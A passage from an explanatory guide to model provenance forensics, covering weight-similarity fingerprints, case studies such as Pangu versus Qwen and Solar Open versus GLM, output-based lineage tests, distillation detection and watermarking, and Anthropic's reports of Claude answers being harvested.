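|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | Fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Code Llama 7B | Trained on 500 billion more tokens | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.999 |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | Pruned, then trained further | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.885 |
| EvoLLM-JP 7B | Merged from three models | 0.999 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.80–0.81 |
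| OLMo 2 7B, compressed | Quantized | Not possible | 0.007 | 0.892 |

The trajectory method is the most consistent, but the direct comparison does better on the merged model, whose weights still line up with those of its parents. HuRef's score for Code Llama would suggest that it is unrelated to Llama 2, although Zhu and colleagues' test links the two beyond doubt. The trajectory method scored a pruned 2.7-billion-parameter model at 0.91 against Llama 2, but a version fine-tuned further on chat data at 0.9996. This looks odd because further training should hardly bring a model closer to Llama 2, so other teams should repeat the measurement.

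### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small feed-forward networks per layer and runs only a few of them for each token. Within days, a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts design and training it further.

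*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) computes the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output attention matrices. This gives four curves per model, each with one point per layer. The paper rescales each curve to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then correlates it with the same curve from another model. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

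The method still works if the weights are shuffled, because shuffling doesn't change a matrix's spread. The curves also stayed close for several models with documented parents, including one that Alibaba itself had upcycled, and Pangu's feed-forward weights had a spread much like Qwen's. But the method reduces a matrix with millions of entries to one number, so each curve has only as many points as the model has layers. Neighbouring points also tend to move together, and a high correlation between two smooth curves is much less surprising than one between two long lists of independent numbers.

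The baseline is also small, with only 66 pairs from twelve models. Some pairs within the Qwen family, which mostly differ in size or generation, reached about 0.9. If separately trained models can score 0.9, 0.927 is not far outside the normal range. Yoon and colleagues gave no false positive rate. They also argued that the fingerprint is robust because it survived Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training. This is circular because it assumes the descent they set out to prove.

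Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. In a statement reported by The Decoder, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model. It acknowledged using portions of open-source code from other models under their licences, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. A developer can use another model's code and still train its own weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but that doesn't show it was wrong.

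The correlation justifies a closer look, but it doesn't establish that Pangu descends from Qwen. A better test would match individual hidden units in Pangu's experts with those in Qwen's feed-forward layers, as the variant for altered models does. If Huawei had copied those layers, the units could well still match after the later training.

### Solar Open and the misleading cosine

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air. Doing so would have broken the Korean contest's "from scratch" rule. He cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalization weights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. A normalization layer keeps signals at a steady size and multiplies each channel by a learned weight. These weights usually start at 1 and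 mostly stay positive.

Upstage held a public session the next day, where Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion and showed training records. On 3 January Ko apologised, saying he had gone public before cross-checking his findings.

The illusion is easy to reproduce. Take two unrelated lists of d positive numbers, each with mean m and standard deviation s. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two lists. Because the lists are unrelated, the products average m², so their sum is about dm². Each list's squared length is about d(m² + s²). Dividing gives

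> expected cosine ≈ m² / (m² + s²)

When s is a tenth of m, this is 1/1.01, or 0.99. It is 96.8% when s is about 18% of m. So the similarity is high because all the numbers are positive and fairly close together, and almost any two models with such weights would show it.

Subtracting each list's mean removes the effect. The lists (9, 10, 11) and (11, 9, 10) have a cosine of 0.99, but after subtraction they become (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0), which have a cosine of −0.5. Cosine after mean subtraction is the Pearson correlation. For unrelated lists of length d, it is about zero and typically deviates by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 channels in these models.

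Sionic AI, which made the accusation, confirmed this on the real weights in its revised study, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Solar and GLM had an average cosine of 0.95, with single layers reaching 0.99, but an average correlation of only 0.01. Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE also reached a cosine of about 0.99 with each of them, with a correlation of 0.02. INTELLECT-3, a fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, scored about 1.0 on both measures. Sionic AI checked whether these weights had been frozen during fine-tuning and found that more than 90% of them had changed in the first three layers.

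Comparing layers that don't correspond would have exposed the mistake even without a third model. Layer 10 of Solar was about as similar to layer 30 of GLM as to layer 10 of GLM. Across all layers, similarity averaged 0.950 for matched pairs and 0.940 for mismatched pairs. If Solar had inherited GLM's weights, the matched pairs should have been clearly more similar than the mismatched ones.

The near-zero correlation refutes the accusation as Ko made it, but it can't prove that Upstage trained everything from scratch. The model has two normalization layers in each of its 47 blocks, and their weights number about 385,000, or 0.0004% of the total. Kim cited the same percentage and said that the other 99.9996% was completely different, but a comparison of normalization weights can't show that. Cisco's tool also uses normalization layers, because fine-tuning barely changes them. That stability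 helps analysts recognise related models, but the Solar case shows that they also need to check separately whether unrelated models differ in these weights.

### Controls for every comparison

The analyst should run the same measurement on unrelated models that resemble the suspect in architecture, size and, if possible, training data. In the Solar case, Phi was the unrelated model. For Pangu, the most useful models to add would be other mixture-of-experts models of similar depth that are known to have been trained from scratch.

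A comparison also needs a known descendant that went through the same kind of change as the one alleged. HuRef's score was 0.994 for Vicuna, which was lightly fine-tuned, but only 0.018 for Code Llama, which was heavily retrained. If the method can't recognise a known descendant of this kind, a low score for the suspect isn't evidence that it is unrelated. Comparing mismatched layers and shuffled units provides a further baseline with little extra work, since it requires only the two models being compared.

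Testing a suspect model against 150 unrelated base models at the 5% level would produce seven or eight false links on average. To keep the chance of any false link at or below 5%, the analyst can divide 0.05 by 150 and require a p-value below about 0.0003. The analyst should also choose the layers, measure and cutoff before the comparison, because trying several measures and reporting the most striking result is another way of making many comparisons.

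When a method gives only similarity scores, the analyst can compare each candidate with a pool of others instead of using a fixed cutoff. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test whether the closest candidate is closer to the suspect model than chance would explain if all candidates were equally distant. If so, they set it aside as a likely ancestor and repeat the test on the rest. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the procedure found both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average. These trials compared the models' outputs, but the procedure accepts other similarity scores. Its formal guarantee limits how often it misses a true ancestor, not how often it names an unrelated model. Unrelated models are rarely all equally distant from the suspect, so one trained on much the same data could still be named.

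## Identify a model from its outputs alone

If the American firm had kept Plover's weights on its own servers, outside analysts could not have compared them with Willow's. They could only have sent prompts and studied the replies. Replies can still link a model to its relatives, but this method has higher error rates than comparing weights, and the way a company deploys a model can hide a real link or create a false one.

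### Clues in ordinary replies

Token counts are the easiest clue to get, because many services charge by the token and report how many each prompt used. An analyst can send a short prompt, then send it again with a Korean sentence added. If the counts are 31 and 54, the sentence takes about 23 tokens. Subtracting cancels out any hidden instructions the service adds to every prompt. The analyst then runs the sentence through public tokenizers and keeps those that give the same count. Repeating this with a few dozen strings in different scripts and programming languages will usually leave one tokenizer or none. A match identifies the model's vocabulary but not its developer, since developers can share a vocabulary. AMD's Instella, for example, would look like DeepSeek-V3 in this test.

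Rare tokens can provide weak evidence of a model's origin. Developers usually build the vocabulary before base training, so it may contain strings that hardly occur in the training text. A model asked to repeat such a string may produce a different word. If the suspect model and a candidate fail to repeat the same strings, they may share training text or weights as well as a vocabulary.

Writing habits, such as stock phrases and a fondness for lists, are easy to notice but hard to use to identify a model. LLMmap, a tool for recognising models, compares replies to eight fixed questions. *Stemma* tested it on related and unrelated pairs of models, with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. It found only 10% of the related pairs overall, and 39% of those in which the known model was a chat model. This task was harder than the one LLMmap was designed for, because fine-tuning changes style.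 Fine-tuning also changes refusals, and a refusal may come from a separate filter that screens prompts rather than from the model.

Some services also return the probability of each token, so the analyst needs far fewer queries. Hu and colleagues search for prompts on which a base model slightly prefers one random word to another. This preference is nearly arbitrary, so an unrelated model should share it about half the time, while a derived model tends to keep it. With token probabilities, one reply per word pair reveals the preference. Without them, the analyst has to repeat the prompt and count how often each word appears. *Stemma* used 100 replies per pair.

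Hu and colleagues tested 463 further-trained and 230 quantized models derived from five base models, and report high detection with almost no false positives. *Stemma* tested a reduced version of the same method, with a third of the word pairs and a fifth of the optimisation steps, because the full version would have taken an estimated 240 days of GPU time. The reduced version got an AUC of 0.516. AUC is the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, so 0.5 is guesswork. Because *Stemma* didn't test the full method, its result doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' findings.

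### What a model calls itself

Asking a model for its name is common but gives weak evidence, because the name may come from the deployment rather than the weights. Chat services wrap each message in a template, and the template for Qwen2.5's chat models inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" unless the operator writes something else. Any company that runs the same weights can put its own name there. One deployment in the *Stemma* tests had instructions for the model to be Stephen Hawking and never admit to being an AI.

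A model can also learn a wrong name in training, without inheriting weights from the model it names, because web pages contain many chatbot conversations and some developers train on another model's answers. So when Kimi K3 called itself Claude, that reply alone did not show how it had acquired the name.

A name the model gives is somewhat more informative if it contradicts the operator's instructions, because the operator presumably didn't supply it. Even then, the analyst should ask many times, in several languages, and report how often each name came up, since a single screenshot shows only that the model can give that answer.

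### Next-token agreement

A better approach measures how often two models continue a text in the same way, and compares the result with unrelated models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Collect unfinished sentences of five to twenty words with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". A famous line is useless because every model completes it alike.
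2. Send the same sentences to the suspect, the candidate parent and a set of control models, which are similar in purpose but not ancestors of the suspect. Record only the most likely first token from each.
3. Calculate the share of sentences on which the suspect and the candidate give the same token. Do the same for the suspect and each control.
4. Test whether the candidate's share is significantly higher than every control's share.

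Suppose Plover gives the same token as Willow on 62% of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest control on 50%. The pooled share is 56%, so the test statistic is

> z = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) = 0.12 / 0.0222 ≈ 5.4

If Plover were no closer to Willow than to the control, a gap this large would occur about three times in 100 million. The formula assumes the two shares came from separate sets of prompts, but they came from the same set, so a paired test would fit the data better. That test uses only the prompts where either Willow or the control matches Plover, but not both.

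Small gaps need more caution. A candidate at 54% against a control at 50% gives z = 1.8 and a p-value of 0.037, which passes the usual 5% cutoff. With many comparisons the cutoff has to be stricter, as it does for weights. Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values and sets a different limit for each. The candidate has to pass every comparison. If there are 50, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/50, or 0.001, the next at most 0.05/49, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

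If all 50 rivals were at 50%, the 54% candidate would fail at the first step and the 62% candidate would pass every step. With 1,000 prompts, a candidate needs a lead of about 7 percentage points over 50 equal rivals, or a little under 4 over a single rival. The correction makes less difference when one rival is much closer than the rest, because that rival's p-value only has to reach 0.05.

When there are several candidate parents, the test first finds which of the candidates and controls is most similar to the suspect. If it is a control, the test reports no parent. Otherwise, the test compares that candidate with all the other candidates and controls.

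### How often the test is right

Nikolić and colleagues used more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two benchmarks. One has ten base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and ten models fine-tuned from each. The other has 57 base models of under 1 billion parameters and 383 parent–child pairs. The team could infer some of these pairs only from names, descriptions or similar weights. Precision is the share of reported parents that are correct, and recall is the share of real links that the test finds.

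| Prompts | Ten bases: precision | Ten bases: recall | 57 bases: precision | 57 bases: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Using more prompts identifies more true parents but lowers precision, because the test also picks up small similarities unrelated to descent. Recall is also limited because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases on the first benchmark and 89% on the second, and more prompts won't help with the rest. Precision came close to 100% when the team named one suspected parent in advance, but the false suspects were random models, which are easy to reject.

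The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second, where many models are specialised. A medical model will look like the parent of another medical model if all the controls are general chatbots.

Separately trained relatives are harder to rule out. Two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the same token on 64% of prompts, and two versions of one Pythia model did so on 62%, compared with 33% for the average pair of base models. The 62% in the Plover example could therefore come from a sibling of Willow trained on the same data, even though the z of 5.4 rules out luck. An analyst should use the candidate's siblings as controls, where they exist.

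### When there may be several ancestors

A fine-tune of a fine-tune has at least two ancestors, and a merged model can have more. Nikolić and colleagues' test names at most one, but Qiu and colleagues' provenance set can include several because their method sets aside the closest candidates one by one. To test whether the closest candidate's lead is more than chance, their program shuffles each prompt's similarity scores among the candidates, which removes any consistent advantage. It does this 1,000 times and adds the candidate to the set if an equally clear leader appears in at most 5% of the shuffles. If no candidate stands out, the set stays empty.

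The guarantee of including every true ancestor at least 95% of the time holds only if there are enough prompts and the true ancestors are the candidates with the smallest average distance from the suspect, which is how the proof defines them. That is a strong assumption, because Qiu and colleagues' measurements show that a grandparent is usually less similar to the suspect than a parent is, and a sibling might be closer than either. The 96% success rate in their trials with two ancestors is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

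Those trials used 100,000 prompts per model and mostly models of up to 3 billion parameters. Results levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, many times what Nikolić and colleagues needed. Larger pools made it harder to identify a single parent, probably because they contained more models from the parent's family.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score" in legal disputes. A high score means only that no candidate stands out, so a developer could get a high score by leaving the real parent model off the list of candidates.

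### Forced choices

All these comparisons become unreliable when the models receive prompts in different formats. A base model continues raw text, while a chat service puts the same text inside a template and the model replies to it. *Stemma* measured next-token agreement with each model in its recommended format and got an AUC of 0.556, hardly better than guessing. With raw text for every model, the AUC was 0.988. *Stemma* ranked pairs by agreement alone, without the control models, so this isn't a test of Nikolić and colleagues' full method. But an analyst who can reach a suspect model only through a chat service should expect the same difficulty.

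*Stemma* uses multiple-choice questions, which leave less room for differences in wording. It starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions with four options each. The known model answers every question four times, with the options rotated so that each one appears once under every letter. The program keeps a question if the known model chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations and prefers it on average to the best alternative, and if an unrelated model chooses that option less than half the time. Wrong answers are more useful because capable models share most of the right ones. The program then selects 40 of the remaining questions, favouring those where the known model has a clear preference that the unrelated model doesn't share.

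The suspect then answers the same 40 questions in all four rotations, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the known model's choice. The method is based on the idea that derived models inherit most of the known model's "decision regions", the paper's term for the sets of questions on which a model picks a given option. Qwen2.5-7B's chat version matched its base model on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched that base on 10. On 40 random questions, the chat version matched on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

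*Stemma* tested 56 models in seven families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. As in the weight tests, related pairs include siblings. The AUC was 0.967, and at a 1% false positive rate *Stemma* found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). It found 93.5% in a second benchmark that varied system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings. The 1% rate allows only six errors among the unrelated pairs, so it is a rough estimate for families outside the benchmark.

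With raw text for every model, *Stemma* had an AUC of 0.965, slightly below that of next-token agreement, but it found more related pairs at the 1% rate (90% against 82%). It needs the known model's token scores to select the questions, so the candidate parent should have open weights. The tests also assume that the suspect's operator hasn't prepared for them. Since MMLU is public, an operator could train a model to answer its questions differently. The team advises against basing an accusation on a score alone.

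### The order of the training data

The developer of the suspected parent can also use a test that shared training data doesn't distort. A model tends to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* uses this to test for descent. The developer takes passages from its own training data and measures how likely the suspect model is to produce each one. Because some passages are easier for any model to predict, it then subtracts an unrelated reference model's figure for the same passage. Finally, it calculates the rank correlation between the results and the passages' positions in the training run.

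An independent model should show no correlation, even if its maker used the same documents, because the developer shuffled them at random. The p-values are therefore exact. The correlations range from 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For a correlation r over n passages, z is roughly r√n. A correlation of 0.01 gives z = 1 with 10,000 passages and z = 10 with a million.

The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, and all but six had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. Three of the clearest exceptions had become much worse at predicting text than their parent models, so the fine-tuning that removed the evidence of their origin had also damaged them. The team also found a probable labelling error. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test found no evidence of that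 version's order in the model (p = 0.91). The model instead matches the order of the original version (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

The test can work without token probabilities, by estimating them from the replies. If the developer has only text that someone else generated, it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Alternatively, it can retrain copies of its model on reshuffled data and check which copy fits the text best. Retraining gave a median p-value of 0.0014 with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 640 tokens of text. Outsiders can rarely run any of these tests, because few developers publish their training data in order. The team suggests that a developer could disclose the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

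### Anonymous models as a check on analysts

We can judge how well people read such clues when an anonymous model's maker later comes forward. The best-known case is Hunter Alpha, a Xiaomi model that many people took for DeepSeek's. In Reuters' tests, reproduced in LexisNexis' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, it described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data. The model had processed more than a trillion tokens, according to TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*, so many developers had had a chance to examine it.

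On 18 March, a week after Hunter Alpha appeared, Xiaomi's MiMo team said the model was an "early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro", The Standard reported. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page now gives the same origin, which adds some weight to Xiaomi's statement because OpenRouter hosted the model.

The self-description was right about the country, but that left many possible developers. According to CraftRigs, a small technology site, the cutoff date misled people because DeepSeek used the same one, but any developer that collected its data at that time could have the same cutoff. Anticipation of DeepSeek-V4 probably contributed too, since RTHK (2026) describes great interest in the unreleased model. The head of the MiMo team, Luo Fuli, had worked at DeepSeek, which might explain a resemblance in style but is no evidence of shared weights.

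A lineage test might not have settled it either. If DeepSeek had trained V4 from new random weights, V4 wouldn't have descended from V3, and a correct test would have found no parent. The same is true of a new Xiaomi base model. Output tests can link a suspect model to weights the analyst can already query, but naming the developer of an entirely new model still depends on habits, tokenizers and guesswork. A list of candidates should therefore always include "none of these".

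Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, tested a model anonymously as Pony Alpha in February 2026 and later revealed it as GLM-5, according to extrasmall0, a personal blog. This case is less useful as a check because the blog reports the outcome but not the earlier guesses, so readers can't tell which clues worked. To measure how accurate their guesses are, analysts would have to publish them with dates and probabilities before the developer identifies itself, and keep the wrong ones online.

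## Test whether the model was trained on another model's outputs

The tests so far could link Plover to Willow, but they can't show whether Plover learned from Cedar's answers, because a student model doesn't have to share any weights with its teacher. Training on the teacher's answers only makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written, and it can pick up that tendency in other ways. For example, the developers of both models may have used answers from the same third model, or the student's developer may have collected web pages that contain the teacher's conversations.

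### Why likeness to a teacher misleads

The obvious test is to collect answers from several possible teachers and check which teacher's text the student assigns the highest probability. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tried this on 19 students they had trained themselves, so they knew each student's teacher. With four candidate teachers, guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The test identified the teacher for two of the seven students of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and for none of the twelve students of the other two teachers used. Comparing the meaning of the student's and teachers' answers worked for all seven of Llama's students, but for only one of the other twelve.

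The obvious test fails because some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues therefore measure a change. They take a reference model, usually an earlier version of the student, and calculate how much better the student predicts a teacher's text than the reference does. They measure prediction by the loss, written ℓ, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token. A lower loss means better prediction. For a question x and a teacher's answer y, the score is

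> f = ℓ_reference(x, y) − ℓ_student(x, y)

Suppose an analyst suspects that Plover learned from either Cedar or another model, Birch, and uses Willow as the reference:

| | Cedar's answers | Birch's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under Willow | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Loss under Plover | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Cedar is more likely than Birch to be the teacher, because fine-tuning Willow into Plover improved predictions of Cedar's answers far more. Plover still predicts Birch's answers better than Cedar's, so comparing only Plover's predictions would point to Birch. However, Willow already predicted Birch's answers well before the fine-tuning. A score of 0.30 means that Plover gives a typical token of Cedar's text about 1.35 times the probability that Willow gives it, because e^0.30 ≈ 1.35.

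The analyst needs the probabilities that the student and the reference assign to text the analyst supplies. These can be computed from published weights, but not from a chat service that returns only its own replies. API access to the teacher is enough because the test uses only its answers. The analyst doesn't need the developer's original questions. Students trained on one public set of maths questions gave the same result when Rawat and colleagues tested them with another set, or even with programming questions.

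### How well it picks a teacher from a list

Rawat and colleagues trained copies of four small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers: Llama, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They used two sets of questions, which gave 24 students, and kept the 19 that had become better at maths. The score identified the right teacher for all 19.

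The score also worked on models that other people had trained. DeepSeek has published six models distilled from its reasoning model R1, and other developers trained a seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's answers. The score correctly identified R1 as the source for all seven, from ten candidates that included models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In one experiment, the score identified each of the three teachers after the student had trained on only 32 of that teacher's answers. But those answers were the only difference between the student and its reference. A developer may train a commercial model on millions of other examples between two versions, and the experiment doesn't show that 32 answers would be noticeable among them.

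The score also depends on the reference model. For students that started from the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B and learned from GPT-OSS, the score was always right with a chat model as the reference and always wrong with the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. The student differs from the base model by all of its chat training, which probably outweighs the teacher's effect. If the reference had itself learned from the teacher, subtracting its loss would remove part of the signal.

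A developer can also make the teacher harder to recognise by telling it how to write. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama answer in a special format, the score found the right teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers first, so that they imitated the student's style, raised this to three.

The most serious limitation is that the test can fail without the teacher's reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes out before its final answer. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the score didn't identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. R1's responses to one set of questions averaged 5,086 words with the reasoning and 284 without it, so most of the text that the students had learned from was missing. Many commercial services show only a summary of the reasoning or none at all. A low score for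 one of their models is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't the teacher.

### Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

Ranking the candidates always puts one of them first, even if the real teacher isn't on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore measure the margin δ, the top candidate's average score minus the runner-up's. A true teacher should score well above the other candidates, while unrelated models should have similar scores. The top candidate counts as a match only if δ exceeds a threshold τ, which the analyst sets beforehand using models with known teachers.

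The leader could still exceed the threshold by luck, so the method includes a significance test. For each of about 200 questions, the analyst subtracts the runner-up's score from the leader's. If these differences have a standard deviation s and there are N questions, the test statistic is

> t = (δ − τ) / (s / √N)

With a margin of 0.25, a threshold of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 200 questions, t is 0.15 / 0.035, or about 4.2, and the p-value is about 0.00002. The analyst multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates minus one, because the leading candidate was not chosen in advance. With four candidates, the corrected p-value is still below 0.0001. If the differences don't follow a bell curve, the analyst uses a rank-based test instead of the t-test. The analyst reports distillation only if the corrected p-value is below 0.05 on two separate sets of questions and both sets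 give the same teacher.

Testing against τ is stricter than testing against zero. With 200 questions, even a tiny lead can differ significantly from zero, and Rawat and colleagues found such leads in models with no teacher on the list.

To measure error rates, they ran every case twice, once with the true teacher on the list and once without. They set the threshold on some models and applied it to others:

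| Models tested | Margin on the correct side of the threshold | True teacher detected | False detection with the teacher removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New student, familiar teacher | 82.9% (63 of 76) | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| New teacher | 60.5% (46 of 76) | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| New student of R1, trained by others | 92.9% (26 of 28) | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

An accuracy of 60.5% is only slightly better than the 50% a program would score by always answering "no", since half the cases had no true teacher on the list. The margin depends mainly on the teacher, so a threshold that suits one teacher can be wrong for another. The test detected all twelve students of the two reasoning models but only one of Llama's seven, because Llama writes no long reasoning trace and its margins were small. Including such small margins when setting the threshold lowers it, which led to the false detections for the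 other teachers. A single threshold set on the team's own students was correct for 15 of the 28 models trained by others, no better than chance.

It is encouraging that the test made no false detections for familiar teachers, but 19 cases are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if the cases were independent, the true rate could be as high as 15%. An analyst who suspects a particular teacher should first train a few students on that teacher's answers and use those students to set the threshold.

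The test missed only one student of R1, s1.1-32B. R1 came first on both sets of questions, with a p-value of about 10⁻³³ on one. On the other, the margin was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176, so the method reported nothing. An analyst could reasonably call such a result suggestive.

### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the score to three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. The clearest result is for Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, because an earlier preview version was available as the reference. DeepSeek's R1 ranked first on both sets of questions, well ahead of the next candidate. Alibaba could have trained on R1's outputs between the two versions, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after the preview in November 2024 and before QwQ-32B in March 2025.

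For R1 itself, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top, with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model, as the reference. Rawat and colleagues added a second check based on o1's unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English set. They measured how much the reference-adjusted loss on o1's answers rose when those characters were replaced by codes. The increase was 0.057 to 0.073 in four students known to have learned from o1, and at most 0.037 in models not expected to have learned from it.

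The increase for R1 was 0.937, almost thirteen times the largest value for a known student of o1. A result this far outside the tested range may be due more to the poor reference than to o1. The team considers this check insufficient evidence on its own, partly because it used only 100 questions.

The result for GPT-OSS is the weakest. OpenAI has released no suitable earlier version, so the team used GPT-2 XL, a far older model, and considered it unlikely to be reliable. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, but both may have been trained on o1's outputs, and o1 is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. Its low rank doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning traces.

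Rawat and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say they can't support definite conclusions. They assume in their tests that the developer used answers from a single teacher in the last stage of training. They don't know which model the score would point to if one model wrote the answers and another rewrote them. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work, so it would be useful for a group with no stake in these models to repeat the tests.

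### Signals that the teacher's owner plants

The owner of a teacher model can make detection easier by watermarking its answers. For each new token, a program uses the last few tokens and a secret key to choose part of the vocabulary as a "green list", then makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text picks up a weaker version of the same preference.

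To test a suspect, the owner gives it n pieces of text and measures how often its next token is green. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a model that never learned from the watermarked answers should choose green tokens at about that rate. For a higher observed rate g, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious p-value:

> p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the suspect picks green tokens 52% of the time. With 1,000 pieces of text, p is 0.45, which is not statistically significant, but with 10,000 it is 0.0003. The test needs no reference model or list of rival teachers, and it works through an API because one sampled token per text is enough.

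The difficulty is that a stronger watermark makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduce this cost by predicting which changes a student will absorb. They run a stand-in student alongside the teacher and adjust each token in proportion to

> q × (1 − L) for green tokens, and −q × L for all others

where q is the probability the stand-in gives to the token and L is its total probability for green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets almost none. The ordinary watermark boosts both equally, and so sometimes pushes the teacher towards odd words. On a set of school maths problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both schemes, the new method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01.

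A p-value of 0.01 is still weak evidence if the owner tests dozens of suspects, though more text could lower the p-value. Rawat and colleagues also point to research in which later training weakened or removed watermarks from a student. The owner must have planted the watermark before anyone collected the answers, and only someone with the key can check the result. A positive test shows that watermarked text reached the student, but not how, and the student's developer may have found the answers in a public dataset.

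Shi, Zheng and colleagues published a third approach in October 2025, for cases where the analyst has the student's weights but not its training data. It needs neither a planted signal nor an earlier version of the student. According to Rawat and colleagues, it creates artificial inputs and computes a statistical score from them. It was designed for image models, so its accuracy on those may not carry over to chat models. The reference-based score currently has better evidence for language models with published weights and a suitable earlier version.

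### What Anthropic found in its logs

A company whose model may have served as a teacher can also look for evidence that someone collected the model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

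Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the buyers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. To identify the companies behind them, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to each request. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek sent requests in matching patterns at coordinated times, and Anthropic used the request data to trace them to specific researchers there. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services.

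Later disclosures gave larger figures. A letter from Anthropic dated 10 June attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave a figure for Alibaba of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added.

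The September figures for different companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek, about a twelfth of Alibaba's total, but over only 14 days. DeepSeek averaged roughly 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with 1.6 million for Alibaba. Some exchanges had other purposes. Anthropic says DeepSeek passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's replies, and that Alibaba used Claude for help with its research software.

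### From queries to a trained model

An accusation of distillation usually combines three claims: that a company queried another developer's model, that it trained its own model on the answers, and that the answers contributed substantially to the resulting model. Provider logs are good evidence for the first claim and much weaker evidence for the other two.

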